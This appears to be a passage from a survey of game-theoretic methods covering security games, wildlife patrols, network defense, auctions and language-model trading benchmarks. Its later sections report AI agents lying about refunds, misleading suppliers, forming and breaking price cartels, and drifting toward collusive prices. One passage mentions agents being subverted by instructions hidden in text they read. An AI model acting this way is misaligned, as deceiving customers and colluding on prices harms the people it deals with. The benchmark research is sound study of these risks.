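More accurate predictions don't always lead to better defense. An error about a target that the defender would cover anyway does little harm, while a small error elsewhere can lead the defender to guard the wrong place. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) therefore trains the attacker model to improve the defender's payoff rather than the accuracy of the predictions. On data from human subjects in games with eight targets, this did up to 33 percent better than ordinary training, but it had no advantage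 with fewer than ten games to learn from.

Other tests use simulated attackers. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) generated 90 games with 4 to 128 targets and random payoffs. Its attackers followed quantal response or one of two other theories of human error. Such a test can show whether a method learns to respond to a known kind of mistake, but not which mistakes real attackers make.

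Opponent-exploitation methods from poker may be harder to transfer to security problems. Jeary and Turrini's methods risk only what they have gained from an opponent's earlier mistakes. Their algorithm needs many rounds and is shown the opponent's hidden information after each one. They mention that others have suggested such methods for cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent. An airport, by contrast, may never be attacked twice by the same group, and its police may never learn what the attackers knew.

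### Rangers and poachers

Poaching provides far more data than terrorism. Rangers at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they found them. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses such records to predict where poachers will strike, then plans patrols that maximize the expected number of detections.

Early versions of the patrol planner used the behavioral models developed for airports and ports. Perrault and colleagues describe this approach as only partially successful on data from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers had found snares in very few places, and a patrol that found none might have missed them. Later versions use machine learning that gives less weight to short patrols that find nothing. The planner still assumes that poachers respond to patrols, but it learns how they respond from data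 instead of deriving it from their assumed payoffs.

In the first field test, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth that the model considered dangerous. They found three sets of snares, more than were found in 91 percent of earlier months. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) calls this result inconclusive because there was no control group. In a later eight-month test across 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer in areas of high predicted risk as in areas of low predicted risk.

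Xu and colleagues ran larger tests at Murchison Falls and at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely visited and didn't tell the rangers the predicted risk. The table combines both trials at Murchison Falls and shows the first of two at Srepok. Each grid cell covers one square kilometer.

| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls: cells with poaching | Distance patrolled | Srepok: cells with poaching | Distance patrolled |
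|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 269 km | 14 of 42 (33%) | 104 km |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 115 km | 5 of 40 (13%) | 111 km |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | 58 km | 0 of 36 (0%) | 84 km |

The differences between risk groups are statistically significant in both parks, but the evidence from Srepok is stronger. At Murchison Falls, rangers covered about twice as much ground per cell in high-risk areas as in low-risk ones, which gave them a better chance of finding poaching. Per kilometer, they found poaching in slightly more medium-risk cells than high-risk ones. That comparison understates the model's performance, since walking twice as far in a cell doesn't double the chance of finding at least one snare. At Srepok, rangers covered similar distances per cell in all three groups, so effort can't explain the difference. The second trial there gave similar results.

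Rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. This figure has the same weakness as the first test in Queen Elizabeth, because it compares one month with the past. The sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and snares may have accumulated in places that earlier patrols had neglected.

These field tests checked the predictions but not the patrol planner. Xu and colleagues also report that avoiding uncertain areas improved detection by an average of 30 percent, but they calculated this figure by scoring both plans with a formula that penalizes uncertainty, and only one of the plans was designed to maximize that score. A field test of the planner would have to assign its routes and ordinary ones at random and count what rangers found on each.

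### Network defense and the cost of a payoff

Methods built on best responses have carried over to security fairly directly, because they don't need to list every strategy. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) gives an example in which someone hides a bomb in one of several boxes, each with its own search cost. Ten boxes can be searched in more than 3.6 million orders, but the searcher can find the best response by dividing the probability that each box holds the bomb by its search cost, then searching the boxes in descending order of that ratio.

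The hider should choose each box with a probability proportional to the effort needed to search it. If two boxes take 1 and 3 units of effort to search, the hider uses the first 25 percent of the time and the second 75 percent, and either order of search takes 3.25 units on average. The researchers know every payoff exactly, as in the border-patrol game used to test the double-oracle method.

In network defense, an attacker tries to take over computers while a defender monitors, resets or isolates them, and neither sees everything the other does. The two sides may also value the same outcome differently, so the game is general-sum. Because no formula gives the payoffs, researchers estimate them by running a simulated network many times with each pair of strategies.

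*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies PSRO, the neural-network version of the double oracle, to this problem. In each round, it takes milliseconds to solve the restricted game, which contains only the strategies found so far. Filling in that game's payoffs takes longer, because 14 strategies per side make 196 pairs, and each pair needs several simulations.

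The method simulates only some pairs of strategies and trains a model to predict the payoffs of the rest. It prioritizes pairs that are likely to be played in equilibrium and whose predicted payoffs are uncertain. An error about a strategy that nobody would play can't do much harm, just as an error about some targets does not affect where guards should go. The method also simulates a few pairs at random, since the model may be confidently wrong about strategies it has never seen.

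The researchers first tested this on artificial games whose true payoffs they knew. The table shows exploitability after 12 rounds as a fraction of the payoff range. In one game, Colonel Blotto, players divide soldiers among battlefields. In the other, each strategy has a numerical quality that helps predict its payoff.

| Method | Simulation runs | Quality game | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
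| Simulate every pair | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Pairs chosen at random, no learned predictions | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |

The new method used two-thirds fewer simulations than the full calculation. This did not measurably worsen the result in the quality game, where the difference between 0.024 and 0.036 could be due to chance. In Blotto, the full calculation was clearly better. Equilibrium strategies there mix 12 of the 21 options on each side, so many more payoffs matter.

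Lanier and colleagues also tighten the error bounds for equilibria computed from estimated payoffs. According to an earlier result, if no payoff is wrong by more than τ, neither player can gain more than 2τ by deviating from the estimated equilibrium. In the two-target example, the largest error is 2, so the bound is 4, the entire value of the better target. The new bounds weight each error by how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned, which made them four to six times tighter in the experiments.

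The mathematics covers errors from any source, but the experiments test only errors caused by too few simulations and imperfect predictions. The researchers explicitly leave out irrational players and incorrect models. More simulations reduce random error, but if the simulator omits a real vulnerability, the payoffs will be wrong however many simulations are run. Faster simulators often leave out details of computers and network traffic, so it is hard to run more simulations without making them less realistic.

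*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) addresses incorrect models more directly by using Berk-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy under whichever of its candidate models best fits what it observes, even if all are wrong. This describes a defender with a wrong model of the network better than an ordinary equilibrium does, but it doesn't guarantee that the defender's strategy is safe.

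Lanier and colleagues' final tests used two simulators, one of an ordinary computer network and one of a network of language-model agents that an attacker can subvert by hiding instructions in text they read. The new method found the least exploitable strategies when the budget allowed only a few simulations. But the researchers measured exploitability within fixed sets of six or seven strategies per side, so the results are only lower bounds, like those from Local Best Response in poker. Local Best Response could choose from the legal actions in a complete set of rules, whereas an intruder may use a technique that nobody has put into the simulator.

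## Comparison with economic problems

Attackers and defenders want roughly opposite things, but people trade because both sides expect to gain. Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for anything above $40 and a buyer would pay up to $60. A sale at any price in between makes them $20 better off in total, and the price only determines how they split that gain. If each secretly writes down a price and they trade when the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, both writing $41 is an equilibrium, and so is both writing $59. Even the buyer writing $0 and the seller writing $100 is an equilibrium, because neither can bring about a worthwhile sale alone. As in Diplomacy, a player can know all the equilibria and still not know which one to expect.

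Economic problems also differ from poker in their private information and rules. A poker player holds one of 1,326 hands, while a bidder might value a painting at any amount, so a bidding strategy has to cover a continuous range of values. Outsiders can only estimate those values, as with the payoffs in security problems. Market organizers can also change the rules, so researchers often want to know how people would behave under rules nobody has tried.

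### An auction with two bidders

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose two bidders each know only their own value for the item, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The winner's profit is their value minus their bid.

If the opponent always bids half its value, its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* then earns 2*b* × (*v* − *b*) on average, which is highest when *b* is *v*/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best response to an opponent who does the same, which makes it an equilibrium. It earns *v*²/2, or 1/6 on average over all values. With *n* bidders, the equilibrium bid is (*n* − 1)/*n* of one's value, so ten bidders would each bid 90 percent of their value.

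Someone who bids their full value wins more often but earns nothing, because they pay exactly what the item is worth to them. The table gives average profits against three opponents.

| Strategy | Opponent bids half its value | Opponent bids its full value | Opponent always bids 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid half one's value | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Bid one's full value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best response | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/8 |

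The equilibrium bidder has no regret against the first two opponents, though it earns only half as much against the second as against the first. Against the third it practically never wins, although it could earn almost 1/8 by bidding just over 1/2 whenever the item is worth more than that.

In two-player poker, an opponent's mistakes can't lower an equilibrium player's expected winnings. In the auction, an opponent who bids too much reduces both its own profit and its rival's, and the money goes to the seller. Small regret therefore shows only that a bidder did well against the opponents it met, and doesn't guarantee any minimum profit against others.

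The seller also loses when bidders bid low. If both bid a quarter of their value, each earns 1/4 on average instead of 1/6, and the seller's average revenue falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Either bidder could earn 7/24 by switching to a best response, so these strategies aren't an equilibrium of a single auction. But anyone who scored only the bidders' profits would rate this pair 50 percent better than the equilibrium pair.

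Changing one rule can reverse the ranking of strategies. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other bidder's bid instead of their own. Each bidder's best strategy is then to bid their full value, whatever the opponent does. If both do so, each again earns 1/6.

### Programs that learn to bid

The economist William Vickrey worked out the equilibrium of the first-price auction in 1961. Most auctions that sell several items at once have no known formula for their equilibrium. Researchers therefore test learning methods on auctions with known equilibria before applying them to the rest.

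Ordinary self-play fails even in the simplest case. A bidder who loses an auction would usually have lost with a slightly different bid too, so it learns nothing. A bidder who wins learns that a slightly lower bid would have been cheaper. A program that learns from one auction at a time therefore lowers its bids until everyone bids zero.

Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* by using average profits. A small neural network turns each bidder's value into a bid. At every step, their method tries 64 random changes to the network, estimates the average profit of each over many simulated auctions, and shifts the network toward the changes that did best. They tested it in 21 settings, and it came close to the exact solution in all 18 that have a known equilibrium. The table shows some of the first-price results. "Profit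 lost" is how much less the network earns than an equilibrium bidder would when its opponents play the equilibrium.

| Distribution of values | Bidders | Profit lost | Typical error in the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 2 | 0.0000 | 0.007 |
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.030 |
| Bell curve, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 0.0079 | 0.368 |
| Bell curve, mean 15, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 0.0169 | 1.880 |

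In the last row, the bids are noticeably wrong but lose very little on average. Among ten bidders, someone with a low value almost never wins, so a bad bid rarely matters and correcting it would barely improve the program's average result. The researchers estimated a loss of about 2.2 at the worst single value. A small average loss can therefore hide poor play in rare situations, much as a poker program can play badly in hands it seldom reaches.

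*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (November 2026) explains why this error is so persistent. It proves that an idealized form of gradient learning converges to the equilibrium of the first-price auction. The error shrinks exponentially with two bidders, but with more than two it eventually shrinks only in proportion to *t*^(−1/(*n* − 2)), where *t* is the training time and *n* is the number of bidders, because low-value bidders get such weak feedback. With ten bidders, halving the error would take 256 times as long.

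When no solution is known, researchers have to estimate how much a bidder could gain by changing strategy. Heidekrüger and colleagues did this for an auction of six items in which four bidders wanted small bundles and two wanted large ones. After 81 minutes on one graphics processor, they estimated that no bidder could gain more than 1 percent of their average profit by switching. An earlier method had needed more than 54,000 processor-core hours, though under its strategies, the most a bidder could gain at any one valuation of the items was smaller. The researchers say that real spectrum auctions, in which governments sell radio frequencies, are still too large for their method.

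The results can nevertheless inform the choice of rules. In *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*, Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues studied a small model of the pricing rules common in spectrum auctions. These rules can give items to bidders who don't value them most. The researchers found that this problem shrinks when bidders dislike risk, and that correlation between bidders' values makes little difference.

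A later method replaces the neural network with a grid of possible values and bids. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2022), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, report that it solves standard symmetric auctions in seconds. If the method settles on one bid for each value, the result must be an equilibrium of the auction on that grid. For values between 0 and 1, *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) suggests making the steps between bids smaller than 1/*n*² for *n* bidders, or less than 0.01 with ten bidders.

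Low regret explains why CFR works in two-player poker, but not why gradient learning works in first-price auctions. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues point out in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) that bidders in these auctions can have almost no regret and still be far from equilibrium. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that low regret ensures near-equilibrium play only under a restrictive condition on how values are distributed. Bürgermeister and colleagues show that gradient learners satisfy a stricter requirement than low regret. In many auctions, the outcomes that meet this requirement approach the equilibrium as the grid gets finer.

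Markets where both buyers and sellers make offers have infinitely many equilibria. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports that the neural-network method also finds equilibria in these markets, though real traders may expect a different equilibrium from the one it finds.

### Competitions between trading programs

Competitions test whether programs can trade with opponents that other people designed. In the original Trading Agent Competition, first held in 2000, each program was a travel agent with eight clients. It bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in many auctions at once, and its score was the value of the clients' trips minus what it spent. A hotel room was useless without matching flights, so a program had to forecast prices and plan trips as well as bid. A high score therefore reflected several skills, only some of them strategic.

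The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition began in 2010 and scores programs on the agreements they reach. It later added a Diplomacy league, in which entrants wrote the negotiating part of a program and an existing program chose the moves. The organizers reported that in 2017 and 2018 no entry did significantly better than the existing program did without negotiation. This tests negotiation more directly than comparing Cicero with the silent Diplodocus, because the tactics stayed the same. The result shows that those entries negotiated poorly, but agreements could still be valuable in Diplomacy.

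### Language models running a shop

Shadarevian and colleagues found that the ranking of language models in generated betting games carried over to a small market and a negotiation. Running a business also requires remembering orders and debts for months. The AI testing company Andon Labs designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to measure this "long-term coherence", using tasks that are each easy on their own.

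The model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. According to The Decoder, a run takes about 2,000 interactions, another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and simulated customers respond to price, weather and the day of the week. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and averages the score over five runs.

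Success means having the most money at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59, compared with $5,478.16 for Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model earned some of this money by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't, misleading suppliers about its purchase history and trying to coordinate prices with competitors. The final balance doesn't distinguish between money kept by not paying a refund and money earned from better stock.

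In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, all three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

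The agreement would have hurt customers, and breaking it hurt the other sellers but helped customers a little. The scores don't distinguish between these effects. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but the balance doesn't show how much came from good management and how much from high prices.

A model can score well without behaving badly. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deceptive behavior, but earned less. It may have given up profitable tricks or been a worse manager. *AutoVend* (2026), which surveys a growing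 number of shop-running benchmarks, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds. Some newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

Real customers add problems that a simulation may leave out. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in mid-2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in a San Francisco office. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because of a badly judged discount scheme. By August, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents were managing seven real vending machines, which people restocked for a fee.

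### An office market with AI negotiators

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees (*Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got $100 to spend and an agent that negotiated without further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and one of these determined which goods actually changed hands. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Because the models were assigned at random and the same people offered the same goods in every copy, this comparison is fairer than most contests between models.

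People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given that the median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The participants hardly noticed the price advantage, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed it. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

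Prices are also an incomplete measure of success. A better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer, so bargaining skill mostly moves money between them. The market as a whole gains when goods go to people who value them more. Counting deals doesn't measure that gain well either, since one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Estimating the total gain would require knowing what each item was worth to its buyer and seller.

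Volunteers who told their agents to bargain aggressively had also chosen higher asking prices, and once the researchers accounted for this, the instruction had no significant effect on prices. The volunteers were colleagues in a friendly market, whereas companies competing for profit might give their agents stronger incentives to mislead or manipulate the other side.

### High prices without an agreement

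The vending-machine models could discuss prices by email. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; revised August 2026) tested whether prices would rise without any communication. In each of 300 rounds, two language models set prices for similar products. Each model saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Both were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should collude.

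The table shows profits and sales per round, calculated from the paper's demand formula. Each unit costs 1 to make. The equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both companies would charge 1.92.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 94 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 73 |
| 1.65 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 | 84 |

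Both sellers earn more when they both charge 1.92 than when they both charge 1.47, but each could earn even more for a while by undercutting the other. High prices can last if each seller expects its rival to respond to a price cut with a price war. Customers then pay more and buy less, and the scoring does not penalize the sellers for either change.

In the main experiment, Fish and colleagues did 21 runs of GPT-4 with each of two instructions. The first was not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second included a note that lower prices usually increase sales. Both led to prices above the single-round equilibrium, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second.

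High prices don't prove that the models colluded skillfully. Some runs with the first instruction ended above 1.92, which reduces both sellers' profits. The models may partly have failed to find better prices, although GPT-4 found the best price every time when it had no competitor.

To test whether concern about price wars in a model's notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced the notes with a warning to avoid a price war. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Notes in favor of undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Concern about price wars in the notes therefore affects prices, but a single note changes them by much less than the gap between 1.47 and 1.92.

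The evidence of punishment is weaker. Under the first instruction, a seller lowered its price by about 1 cent in the next round for every 10 cents its rival's price fell. Such a small response would hardly deter undercutting, though the models might react more strongly to a deep and lasting cut.

The better instruction also depended on the opponent. Two sellers with the first instruction earned more than two with the second. But when the researchers paired one of each, the seller with the second instruction charged less and earned more than its rival. A company that tested each pricing agent only against copies of that agent would have picked the first instruction, which earned less in direct competition.

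Newer models can behave similarly. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the first condition with GPT-5.2 in 21 runs. The average price was 1.79, and profits averaged 27.2 per seller, compared with 22.3 in the single-round equilibrium and 33.8 under a monopoly.

Fish and colleagues also had GPT-4 bid in repeated first-price auctions where two bidders valued the item equally. In a single auction, the equilibrium is for both to bid the full value and earn nothing. When told that lower bids bring higher profits, each bidder earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent when told that higher bids win more often. One of the two always won the item, so the extra profit came entirely from the seller, who received about 77 percent of the item's value instead of 99 percent. Two poker players can't both gain in this way, because each can win only what the other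 loses.
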